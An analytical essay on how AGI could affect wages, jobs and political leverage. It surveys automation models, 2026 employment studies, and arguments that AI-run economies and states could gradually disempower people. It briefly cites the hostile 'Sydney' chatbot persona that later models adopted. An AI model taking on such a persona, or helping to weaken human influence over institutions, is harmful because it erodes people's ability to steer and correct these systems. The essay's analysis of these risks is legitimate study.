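*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) describes a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. Extra machines raise the pay of people who do the remaining tasks, but automation leaves fewer of those tasks. If automation goes too fast, wages can fall even though people still do some tasks. When machines can do 80% of the tasks, workers with four machines each earn what they did before automation, while workers with 16 each earn more than six times as much. Once machines can do every task, extra machines don't raise wages at all.

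Whether an economy ever reaches the last row depends on how much very complex work there is. If there is a most complex task, machines can eventually do it, and Korinek and Suh find that wages then collapse however much people save and invest. If complexity has no upper limit, wages rise forever when enough of the economy's work is extremely complex, but eventually collapse when too little is. In one scenario without AGI, wages and output keep growing at about the pace of the past century. In the most aggressive scenario, machines can do everything within five years, which matches the shorter of AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimates.

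Korinek and Suh also find that slowing automation could bring workers large gains, though with a growing loss of output. In the table, if an economy with 16 machines per worker stopped automating at 80%, wages would be 6.25 instead of 1, but output per worker would be 12.5 units instead of 17.

Nobody knows how much extremely complex work there is. Human intuition is a poor guide to how complex a task is, since AI solved famous mathematics problems before it could reliably tidy an unfamiliar kitchen.

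### When pay depends on the cost of compute

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, looks at the end of this process. He assumes that AI can do every kind of valuable work if it has enough compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. For each kind of work he writes

*X* = *L* + *Q* / α

where *X* is the amount of work done, *L* is the amount people do, *Q* is the compute assigned to it, and α is the compute that AI needs to reproduce one unit of human work. The plus sign matters a lot. As long as people and machines do different essential tasks, better machines make people more productive. Once either can do the work, a person only adds to the total, and is worth the compute that he or she saves. The wage is then

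*W* = *A* × CEU

Here *W* is the wage for a particular skill, and *A* is the value of one unit of compute. CEU stands for compute-equivalent units, the compute AI would need to do the most demanding work someone with this skill can do.

Suppose a surveyor spends an hour inspecting a house and another hour writing the report. If the survey sells for $80 and she has no other costs, she earns $40 an hour.

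First, AI learns to write the report for $2, so the surveyor can inspect two houses in the time one survey used to take. If the price stayed at $80, she would earn $78 an hour. More surveys will push the price down, but she will earn more than her previous $40 an hour as long as the price stays above $42. At $60, she earns $58 an hour. Her pay rises because reports are plentiful and inspections are still scarce. This happens only if customers want more surveys and newcomers can't quickly join the trade.

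Then AI learns to inspect houses too, using cameras and a small robot. Suppose replacing an hour of her work takes four units of compute at $0.50 each, including the use of the robot. In the formula, *A* is $0.50 and CEU is 4, so *W* is $2. A customer who can buy the inspection for $2 won't pay her $58, so her pay for that work can't stay much above $2.

The cap applies only to inspections, so she may earn more at other work. If she can also testify in court, and AI would need $30 of compute for an hour of that, she can charge up to $30. The cap also changes with the price of compute and the amount needed. If compute became scarce and its price rose to $10 a unit, she could again earn $40 an hour from inspections. If better algorithms halved the compute needed, the original $2 cap would fall to $1. Where the legal minimum wage is $10, an employer who could get inspections for $2 would not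 hire her.

### Whether workers end up poorer

Restrepo concludes that total wages would be at least as high with AGI as without it. Workers could in principle set up a zone with no AGI and produce what they produced before. In a competitive economy that already uses everyone where they add most, moving them into that zone can't raise output, so they must be earning at least as much outside it. This is compatible with a wage of $2 if AI has also made nearly everything else cheap. But a surveyor whose trade AI takes over first may be worse off, because her wage falls while her rent stays the same.

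The comparison is also with an economy in which computers do no work. The last row of the table passes this test because wages there are 1, as they were before automation, but workers with 16 machines each have lost most of the 6.25 they earned when machines could do 80% of the tasks. Today's wages already reflect much partial automation, so a guarantee based on the first row doesn't protect them.

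Restrepo adds that the argument fails if production also needs another scarce input, since the zone without AGI would have to compete with data centres for land and energy. He thinks AGI would help expand the supply of both. Even if it didn't, the combined income from wages and land would still rise, though this would mainly benefit people who own land.

The outlook is worse for workers' share of income. If *Q* is the available compute and *H* is the compute needed to reproduce all human work, the labour share can't exceed *H* / (*Q* + *H*). When *Q* is nine times *H*, the share is at most 10%, and it goes to zero as *Q* grows. Such a fall may also reduce workers' political influence.

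Wages could still grow. In an extension of the model, AI also does scientific research, and better technology makes compute and labour more valuable. How fast wages grow depends on β, a measure of how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and compute grows by 10% a year, Restrepo's equations imply that wages grow by 10% a year and output by 20%.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, describe these as predictions about a world with AGI and abundant compute, and compute is not abundant yet. Restrepo uses a 2023 estimate, which will be out of date, that the world's computers can perform 10²¹ operations per second in total. Restrepo puts a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so those computers would have matched between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. But AI doesn't need as much compute as a brain to check an invoice, so compute could be plentiful for accountancy while still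 scarce for surgery.

Workers' incomes during the transition also depend on what holds automation back. If the limit is a shortage of compute, Restrepo finds that total wages rise throughout, although particular skills lose value for a time. If compute is plentiful and only algorithms are missing, employers automate a task as soon as AI can do it, and workers can lose income suddenly. Both limits are present to some degree in late 2026. AI use is still expensive, and at list prices the median OpenAI researcher's use comes to $300 for each hour of an eight-hour day. The company's agents also fail at most tasks that involve writing code to serve models, and the obstacle there seems to be ability.

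### Comparative advantage

Many economists expect people to have work even if AI is better at everything, because AI can't do everything at once. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, discuss the comparison of people with ants. A far more capable AI might still gain from trading with people, since doing their work would take time away from something else.

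Suppose an hour of compute can produce either 20 house surveys or 10 drug designs, while a person can produce one survey an hour and no drug designs. Each survey the person does frees enough compute for half a drug design. If a design is worth $4, it makes sense to pay the person up to $2 for each survey. Comparative advantage therefore gives the person's work some value, but not necessarily enough to live on. Horses kept a comparative advantage in pulling carts after lorries arrived, but the work most of them could do was worth less than the cost of their feed.

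Restrepo also objects that if people specialised in one essential kind of work and AI did the rest, AI work would keep growing while human work stayed fixed. The economy could then keep growing only if compute moved into the work people did as well. He points out that in trade theory, a very large country trading with a small one may make both goods itself and set their relative price. Here AI would be the large country and people the small one.

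The claim is right as long as compute is scarce relative to demand. It doesn't depend on special regulation, but it assumes that hiring someone costs little beyond the wage. Amodei's point about transaction costs matters because training, insuring and supervising a person could easily cost more than $2 an hour. A government could strengthen the workers' position by taxing compute or limiting data centres, but would give up some of the benefits of AI.

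### Essential tasks that resist automation

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) studies "weak links", tasks that a product can't do without and that other tasks can't easily replace. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of inverting matrices, which computers do extremely fast, though people still decide which matrix to invert. Making one task free can't save more than the task used to cost. If a bank spends 2% of its budget on software, free software, however good, makes the bank about 2% cheaper to run.

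Jones and Tonetti find that machines' productivity at a given task has risen at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation helps mainly by moving work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's notes on a talk by the two economists, attributes around half of past economic growth to automation. But growth can't accelerate much until machines do the vast majority of the "weak link" tasks, the ones that limit total output, so the largest gains come late.

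The main dispute is how late a growth explosion would come. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites figures from Jones and Tonetti's paper in which output is only 4% higher by 2040 and the explosion becomes detectable some time after 2100. In the fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, predicts at least 30% by then, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Jones and Tonetti base their estimates on decades in which engineers automated one task at a time. A system that can learn most tasks could remove many weak links within a few years, and this would be hard to foresee from the historical data.

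A slow transition would be very good for workers, because people who do the last scarce tasks earn a lot. In the table, their wage is 6.25. But the argument doesn't identify a task that will always need a person. In Restrepo's model, AI eventually does the work that the economy can't grow without, such as producing energy or food, because a shortage of it costs so much.

Unlike comparative advantage, this protection doesn't depend on scarce compute, because even unlimited compute doesn't help with a task for which nobody has a working algorithm. Regulation can also create weak links. If the law requires a doctor to sign every prescription, doctors stay scarce even when AI prescribes better. But a legislature can repeal such a law, and patients waiting for treatment may want it repealed.

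### Customers who want a person

Some customers care whether a human does the work. People still pay to watch human chess players decades after computers became better at chess, and many will want a human priest or nanny.

Restrepo doubts that a preference for the human touch will protect much work. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from the best available medical AI because it lacked that touch, and suggests that enough compute can make up for whatever an artificial therapist lacks. People may still do some work because automating it isn't worth the compute. His examples of work that the economy can grow without include hospitality, the arts and judging court cases. But pay for the work left to people can't rise above the cost of automating it, or someone would automate it.

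This conclusion assumes that extra quality can always make up for the absence of human workers. That is convincing for medicine, where the patient wants to get better, but weaker for a wedding or a football match, where the customer may be paying for the people themselves. If people kept spending a fixed part of their income on such things, the labour share would never reach zero. By the first formula, if output grew tenfold and the labour share fell from 60% to 10%, average wages would still rise by two-thirds.

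Abundant compute would help this market by making customers richer. But most customers with money would be the compute's owners, so workers' pay would depend on what those owners like and how many of them there are, since a small group can use only so many services. Regulation matters mainly for keeping sellers honest. Customers can't pay extra for a human therapist if they can't tell whether they are talking to one, so this market probably needs labelling rules. It is also unclear how many people would enjoy such work.

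### No sudden milestone

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan told a machine-learning conference in Seoul on July 9, 2026 that nothing AI companies achieve in a laboratory "will suddenly put us all out of work". His talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), applies a framework that he and Sayash Kapoor call "AI as normal technology". They argue that AI is as transformative as the industrial revolution but, like electricity, must go through a long process of product development and adoption before it changes the economy.

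In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra summarises one of Narayanan's arguments, that an agent that books travel has to encounter failures in real conditions to learn from them. Its developers must wait for that experience, and customers may not want to be test subjects.

Narayanan makes an exception in the framework for discontinuities, such as AI that rapidly improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously, but thinks no single milestone would end employment overnight. He also expects future jobs to be radically different, with people and AI working together in what he calls "co-superintelligence".

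He is probably right that the change won't be sudden. A hospital can't replace its nurses on the day a laboratory announces a result. But if employers handed 5% of today's work to AI each year, AI would be doing all of it after 20 years, so we can't infer where wages will settle from the speed of adoption. Adoption can also be quick where testing is easy, as programmers have found, and new companies that rely on AI from the start don't have to wait for old ones to reorganise.

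The argument depends on whether customers, courts and regulators keep asking for evidence before they trust a system with important work, not on whether compute stays scarce. A government that feared losing a race with a rival might drop those requirements.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most closely watched evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. The paper follows a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in total, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could do.

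They find no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three. A year earlier, that gap was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

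The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people. Separations also fell, and among young workers they fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. Base pay hardly changed with exposure, although the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

The researchers also used data on how people use Claude, which separate automation from augmentation. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds grew by about 10 percentage points less where AI use leaned one standard deviation more towards automation. Augmentation had no such association, and where it was common, employment of workers aged 41 to 49 grew slightly faster. This pattern is consistent with the task model and is the study's best evidence that AI contributed to the gap.

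There are also reasons for doubt, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause:

- The gap between the most and least exposed occupations halves, from 18 to 9 percentage points, once they control for how many workers in an occupation have degrees. Something else may have gone wrong for graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI is especially good at what universities teach, so the control may also remove part of AI's own effect.
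- Exposed jobs boomed in the pandemic and began to lose ground in 2020, well before ChatGPT. Of the roughly 30-point relative fall since then, about 13 points only reversed the boom. The other 17 are harder to dismiss.
- In a national survey, the gap between 2022 and 2024 was only 2.2 points, and it could have been zero. The ADP figure for the same period was 13.2. The ADP sample has too many large firms and exposed occupations to represent the whole country.

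The gap remains when the researchers exclude technology companies or control for interest rates or remote work. However, other researchers using different data found that remote work accounts for much of the pattern.

### Denmark and France

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces to find out who actually used AI. The workers were in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accounting, journalism and software development. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024, then compared how workers and workplaces with and without chatbots fared before and after ChatGPT's release.

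The differences in earnings and hours were close to zero, and the estimates rule out average effects of more than 2%. That was true even for people who used chatbots every day. But about 8% of users had taken on new tasks because of chatbots, such as reviewing AI output, rising to about 17% where employers promoted the technology. Most users who saved time spent it on other tasks. Users were also more likely to have changed occupation. Those who did saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other employed people's, but they were too few to affect the average.

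Young Danes in exposed occupations lost ground, as young Americans did, but the firms that adopted AI did not cause this. French data show the same pattern. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, finds that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not clearly differ from employment elsewhere. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) puts the fall in junior hiring for office jobs at 28%, and Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29.

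The results therefore differ mainly because the comparisons differ. Comparing occupations reveals a problem for young people that barely shows up when firms that use AI are compared with those that don't. AI may not be the cause, or its effects may spread beyond the firms that use it. For example, if clients draft their own contracts with a chatbot, every law firm needs fewer trainees, including those that have never bought any AI, so a comparison between law firms would miss the effect.

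The Danish records also end in 2024, when the AI in use was mostly chatbots, so they don't show what effect agents that complete a day's programming have had since.

### The American labour market in late 2026

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used a national household survey from June, July and August 2026, when new graduates look for their first jobs. They studied people aged 22 to 25 who had left education with a bachelor's as their highest degree. Unemployment in this group did not spike compared with earlier summers, and did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment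 was higher where people could work remotely.

The payroll and survey results conflict less than they seem to. A graduate who can't get a programming job and manages a shop instead is missing from the exposed occupations in the payroll data but is still employed. The survey also includes few people of any given age and occupation, so it could easily miss a moderate effect.

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), unemployment was 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier. Among people over 25 with a degree, it fell from 2.9% to 2.4%. These figures are hard to reconcile with mass displacement of office workers. But employment also fell over the year, by about 120,000, while the number of unemployed people fell by about 910,000. On balance, unemployment fell because people left the labour force. AI is only one possible reason, along with retirement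 and lower immigration, and participation has hardly changed since January.

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, after adding an average of 67,000 a month over the previous year. Hourly pay was 3.0% higher than a year earlier. Rainey (*US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026) puts inflation at 3.7% over roughly the same period, so the average worker's hourly pay bought slightly less. Rainey also quotes an economist who called the report "awesomely strong" because nearly everyone who wants a job has one.

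The payroll result would not be visible in national employment totals even if AI had caused all of it. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57% of them were in the more exposed occupations. An 11% fall in employment among that 57% reduces total employment by about 0.6% at most, which growth elsewhere easily offsets.

### What the job data cannot show about AGI

All these figures come from an economy in which AI does some tasks and people do the rest. In the table, wages in an economy with 16 machines per worker rise until well past the point where machines can do half the tasks, but still end up at 1. A pay rise in 2026 would fit that path as well as one on which wages rise forever, and so would the weak job market for the young.

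Current methods for measuring AI's harm to workers would also stop working under AGI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure the harm to young workers by comparing exposed occupations with less exposed ones, which people can also move into. If AGI exposed every occupation, a study could find no gap between occupations while wages fell in all of them.

Better evidence about AGI would come from jobs in which AI can already do every task. If Restrepo is right, pay in those jobs should follow the cost of the compute needed to do the same work, falling when the work takes less compute and rising when chips are scarce. None of these studies measured whether pay follows that cost.

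## How being needed gives people influence

If pay comes to follow the cost of compute, the surveyor from the last section will lose leverage as well as income. Leverage is the influence people get from being able to withhold something others need. An employer who needs her has to listen when she threatens to leave. A government that depends on taxes from people like her has a reason to keep them healthy, trained and reasonably content.

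Being needed gives people influence only if they are free to withhold their work. Plantation owners in the American South depended completely on enslaved workers, who had almost no say because owners could whip them for refusing. Several researchers argue that modern governments and markets treat people fairly well partly because they need workers who are free to stop or leave. If the researchers are right, AI that can do people's work would weaken one of the reasons institutions serve the public.

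### What a strike costs the state

Suppose a state collects 100 a year in revenue, 60 of it from people's work. Half the workers go on strike for better schools. The strike would cost the government 30 and the schools would cost 10, so even a government that cares only about money pays for the schools. Years later, AI does most of the work and labour brings in only 5 of the 100. The same strike now costs 2.5, less than the schools, so the government lets it continue.

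| Revenue from labour | Cost if half the workers strike | Cost if all strike | Response to a strike by half, if conceding costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 60 | Concedes |
| 40 | 20 | 40 | Concedes |
| 20 | 10 | 20 | Could go either way |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | Refuses |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 | Refuses |

Workers would win the same strike whether labour contributed 60, 40 or 25, so they might not notice their position getting worse. They would start losing while labour still brought in nearly a fifth of all revenue. Better organisation would delay this, because a strike by all workers succeeds until labour's contribution falls to 10. After that, they could still win small concessions, but no longer the schools.

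Total revenue also matters. If AI raised it to 1,000, the schools would cost the government only 1% of its income. The government would have no financial reason to give in, but it might do so out of mild goodwill or to quiet complaints. People could therefore get better schools than they have now and still be unable to insist on them.

A few people might gain leverage. If a hundred electricians could shut down the data centres that bring in most of the government's revenue, the government would listen to them carefully. They might use that leverage to ask for something that benefits the wider public, such as better schools, or for higher pay for electricians.

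The example leaves out votes, law, norms and force. A government may fund schools because it expects angry parents to vote it out otherwise, even if the strike costs it nothing. A court may order it to provide schooling that the constitution promises. Ministers may think it shameful to leave children untaught. Force can help either side. Strikers can riot, and the government can send in the police, who may break a strike even when labour brings in 60.

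These protections depend on people to count votes, carry out court orders and decide whether to fire on a crowd, even though none of them depends directly on how much tax people pay. AI could take over some of those jobs too.

### Why elites extended the vote

Voting rights may themselves have begun as a concession. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoğlu and James Robinson argue that the wealthy men who governed countries such as 19th-century Britain gave poorer people the vote because they feared revolution, even though the new voters could then tax them. The elite could have promised the poor money instead, but it could have broken that promise once the unrest had passed. Extending the vote made the promise believable because it changed who would decide future taxes.

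On this account, people who were dangerous for a short time gained power that lasted much longer. Citizens of democracies already have the vote, so they might keep some power even if they lose their economic leverage. But they can count on keeping the vote only as long as taking it away is risky for the government. A government that abolished elections in 1920 would have risked a general strike, and it would have relied on soldiers whose own families were losing the vote. A government with automated police and little need for taxpayers would risk less.

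Acemoğlu and Robinson's explanation is more about the threat of revolt than the value of work. Other scholars give more weight to rivalry between political parties or to changing ideas about equality. If changing ideas were a major reason people gained the vote, voting rights may be safer than the strike example suggests.

### Six claims about gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply similar reasoning to the economy and culture as well as the state. They make six claims, which in simplified form are:

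1. Large systems such as economies and governments broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People steer these systems explicitly, for example by voting, and implicitly, because the systems need human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of steering weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
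5. The systems influence one another, so a problem in one can make the others worse.
6. If several of them drift away from what people want, people could end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes.

The difference between explicit and implicit steering is easiest to see with examples.

| System | Explicit steering | Implicit steering |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Strikes, boycotts, refusing to work in some industries | Companies need workers, and customers who earn wages |
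| Culture | Teaching, criticism, moderating what others publish | Ideas need living people to believe them and pass them on |
| State | Elections, public consultations | Governments need taxpayers, soldiers, officials and general compliance |

Implicit steering is hard to notice because nobody has ever lived without it. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. No vote is needed for farmers, shippers and baristas to supply a customer with coffee. They do it mostly for their own benefit, and she can pay them because she has done something useful for somebody else.

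Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that governments became more responsive to their citizens because they relied on them. A country that needed skilled workers and a motivated army had good reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even dictators need police officers, who can refuse orders, so they can't treat the officers' families too badly.

Culture is the least obvious case of people having influence because they are needed. Ideas have needed living people to spread them, which has always put some limit on how harmful a successful idea can be. A cult that tells its members to stop eating, for example, will soon die out. If AI systems wrote and spread ideas among themselves, an idea could keep spreading after ruining the people who believed it. The nearest real example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in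 Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and newspapers wrote about it, so it entered the training data of later models. Some models from other companies then adopted the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney shows that AI can easily reproduce a pattern nobody designed. But it did little harm, and it isn't evidence that ideas can succeed without people, because it spread through people who found it interesting.

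The third claim is that replacing people weakens both kinds of steering. A harmful industry that can't recruit decent people could use AI instead. Politicians could keep winning elections while asking AI which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means. Voters would find those laws harder to understand, and so harder to oppose.

Companies would have strong reasons to replace people with AI even if nobody wanted this result. Employers must pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human workers, while few such requirements apply to AI. Students may also stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which would leave employers short of skilled people and more in need of AI.

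People could lose some influence before they lose their jobs. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete first with teams of people and AI. If those teams are faster but produce work that doesn't reflect their human members' values, they could take over important work and gradually move it away from what people want, even though those members would still have jobs.

The fourth claim is that AI could make the effects of existing bad incentives worse. A website that earns money from attention already has a reason to publish addictive material, and an AI could test far more versions of that material than any human editor could.

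### How losses spread

Kulveit and colleagues argue that harmful influence can spread through the same connections that people usually expect to restrain institutions. Governments regulate companies, for example, and public opinion restrains governments. But tobacco companies used their profits for decades to shape both government policy and public attitudes to smoking. Companies that profit from replacing workers could do the same, and favourable laws would then increase their profits.

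Attempts to repair one system can also put more strain on another. Suppose wages collapse and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can afford to live, but they now depend on the government they used to fund. It can threaten to withhold their income, whereas in the strike example people could threaten to withhold something from the government. Asking the government to protect people from manipulative AI content would similarly give it more power over what they read.

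A solution to lost wages therefore has to include some protection against the government that pays the money, even though governments may not abuse this power.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two results. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, but their share of influence shrinks. This could happen in a nation with fast growth, little crime and excellent public services. They compare it to the situation of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which now produce more elaborate art and reach wider audiences but have little influence in the countries around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy, or suppliers might stop making things that only people buy. People could find food hard to afford even if entertainment were nearly free.

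Kulveit and colleagues think the second result could plausibly end in human extinction, but the first doesn't automatically lead to the second. People who still owned most property, or could still tax those who did, would keep buying food, and somebody would keep growing it. For the second result to happen, people would have to lose those protections too. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes ways this could happen but doesn't estimate how likely they are.

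Neither result requires an AI that disobeys. A hiring system could find the cheapest good worker, a company's planning system could raise profits, and a government's system could cut administrative costs, all as instructed. No one would have asked any of them to preserve citizens' influence. This is why Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is "not sufficient". They also say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

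### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes a narrower argument about incentives. It argues that states and companies care about ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten the position of those in charge. Silicon Valley companies badly needed engineers, for example, so they gave them free meals and did their laundry. The title refers to the claim that governments and companies that earn their income from AI will lose the incentive to invest in people.

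Teaching jobs, for example, may not be safe, even though most parents will probably always want a human teacher for their children. A government that expects no taxes from the pupils when they grow up has less reason to pay for the school, and parents without wages can't pay for it themselves.

Drago and Laine compare such a government to a rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil. Rulers who get their money from oil don't need a productive population to tax, and may spend only what it takes to get the oil to the port. Drago and Laine think AI would be worse than oil in two ways. AI doesn't run out, whereas the prospect of oil running out gives Saudi Arabia a reason to develop other industries and train people to work in them. AI could also replace the human soldiers and officials that oil states still need.

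They give an older example of how technology can change who matters. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so a small elite of warriors in chariots could dominate everyone else. Iron later made it possible to arm many ordinary people. Power became less concentrated, and inequality fell.

Anyone who draws the comparison with oil states has to explain why those states differ so much. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and the same autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor. So *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for taxing AI use, exaggerates when it says most people in states such as Oman live in "abject poverty".

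The comparison comes from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who find that autocrats with resource wealth build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. This counts against the idea that resource wealth alone makes rulers neglect people. It also supports the broader argument about leverage, because Omanis benefited when their ruler feared revolt. Drago and Laine expect this protection to fail under advanced AI, since surveillance would reveal most plots early and cheap drones could defeat an uprising.

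They suggest watching the sources of government revenue for warning signs. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, and they would worry if that share approached an oil state's reliance on oil. But by their own figures, oil provides about 30% of revenue in Norway, and mining provides about a third in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The two governments rely on resources to a similar degree but treat their people very differently, so the share alone is a poor warning sign.

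### Oil and democracy

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross tested the link between oil and democracy across 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He scored each state's democracy from 0 to 10 and compared the score with the state's reliance on oil exports five years earlier, allowing for income, religion, membership of the OECD group of rich industrial countries and the state's earlier score. He estimated that relying on oil as much as Nigeria or Kuwait did lowered a state's score by about 1.5 points.

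The effect was much larger in poor countries. In Ross's model, a country of 20 million people that starts exporting $10 billion of oil a year loses 0.93 points if its average income is $800, but only 0.16 if it is $8,000. Large oil discoveries had no discernible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

Exports of food and other crops did not harm democracy. Farming employs many people, so this fits the idea that governments behave better when their income depends on human work. But crops also bring less money directly to the state, which could explain the result just as well.

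Ross found some support for the idea that taxation makes governments accountable. When he controlled for the share of government revenue that came from taxes on goods, incomes and profits, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17%. Most of the effect therefore had some other cause, such as spending on patronage or the army. The link with taxes disappeared when he allowed two or three years for taxes to have an effect, which doesn't fit well with a slow loss of influence. His measure also combines taxes on people with taxes on companies. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would count as one that taxes heavily, so his result doesn't show whether it matters that the taxpayers are human.

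A more basic problem is that Kuwait differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. Ross mentions in a footnote that oil had no significant effect when he controlled for each country's fixed characteristics, which in practice means comparing each country with itself over time. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, focused on this kind of comparison, using data going back to 1800, and concluded that there was no resource curse.

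Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, reexamined the same data and argued that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the years before the 1970s, but they found a pronounced curse since about 1980. Foreign companies took most of the profit from oil in developing countries until the 1970s, when governments began to capture it. Averaging over two centuries would hide this change.

Ross was defending his own theory there, but other researchers have supported it. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) cites an analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies that found that oil harms democracy. Ross also answers the suggestion that bad government causes reliance on oil. Companies explore less in badly governed countries, which should make the curse look smaller than it is. No country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become democratic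 since 1960.

Researchers still disagree about whether oil hinders democracy. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, find no robust long-run effect on three measures of democracy and rights. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, point out that oil money arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela, and that Indonesia and Mexico became democratic despite their oil. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's finding that Latin America's oil-rich countries have on average been more democratic than the rest of the region.

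There is good evidence that oil has helped autocrats stay in power since the 1970s. The evidence that oil turns democracies into autocracies is mixed, and some studies find that it makes democracies more stable. This supports a weaker version of the intelligence curse than the one Drago and Laine defend. AI income would probably make existing autocrats harder to remove, but it would not necessarily destroy an established democracy.

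Andersen and Ross's explanation also suggests that it matters who gets the money. Most countries have no leading AI company. If AI replaced their workers, the profits would go abroad, and their governments would lose income tax and gain little in return. Those governments would be poor and might need their remaining taxpayers more than ever. The comparison with oil states therefore fits the United States or China much better than Portugal.

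### What Norway shows

Norway found oil after decades of stable democracy, with a capable civil service, little corruption and an active press. It saved much of the money in a national fund, now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each person. Drago and Laine conclude that good institutions can break the curse, but they doubt many countries could build them in time. They also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic avoided the harm.

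Norway is good evidence that a government can receive a lot of money that doesn't depend on its citizens' work and still serve them. But about 70% of its revenue comes from other sources, and Norwegians still staff its hospitals, army and oil platforms. A general strike would be a disaster for the government, so Norway belongs near the top of the strike table and is weak evidence about states at the bottom.

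No oil state has been there either. Even the richest have needed people to guard the palace.

### Pensioners and children

Most rich countries protect many people who don't work. Pensioners and disabled people would be among the first to lose protection if it depended on being productive, yet pensioners often benefit more from government budgets than young workers do. The prospect of future work could explain why countries protect children, but not why they protect people in their eighties.

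One reply is that these groups live among workers who have reasons to protect them. Workers expect to grow old themselves, and most have parents or children. This is true, but similar reasons would exist in an economy without jobs. People would still have relatives, and everyone would have an interest in the system that paid them.

In a debate below the essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a participant defending Kulveit's side gives a better reply. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. A population of only pensioners would therefore be much more vulnerable to a single bad decision, even if such decisions were no more common than now.

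Pensioners protect their pensions partly by voting, and in a country without jobs, everyone else would vote to protect their income too. The example of pensioners shows that people don't have to work to be safe. But we can't infer from it what would happen if elections stopped mattering, because pensioners have never had to protect themselves with neither votes nor working relatives.

### Whether aligned AI would be enough

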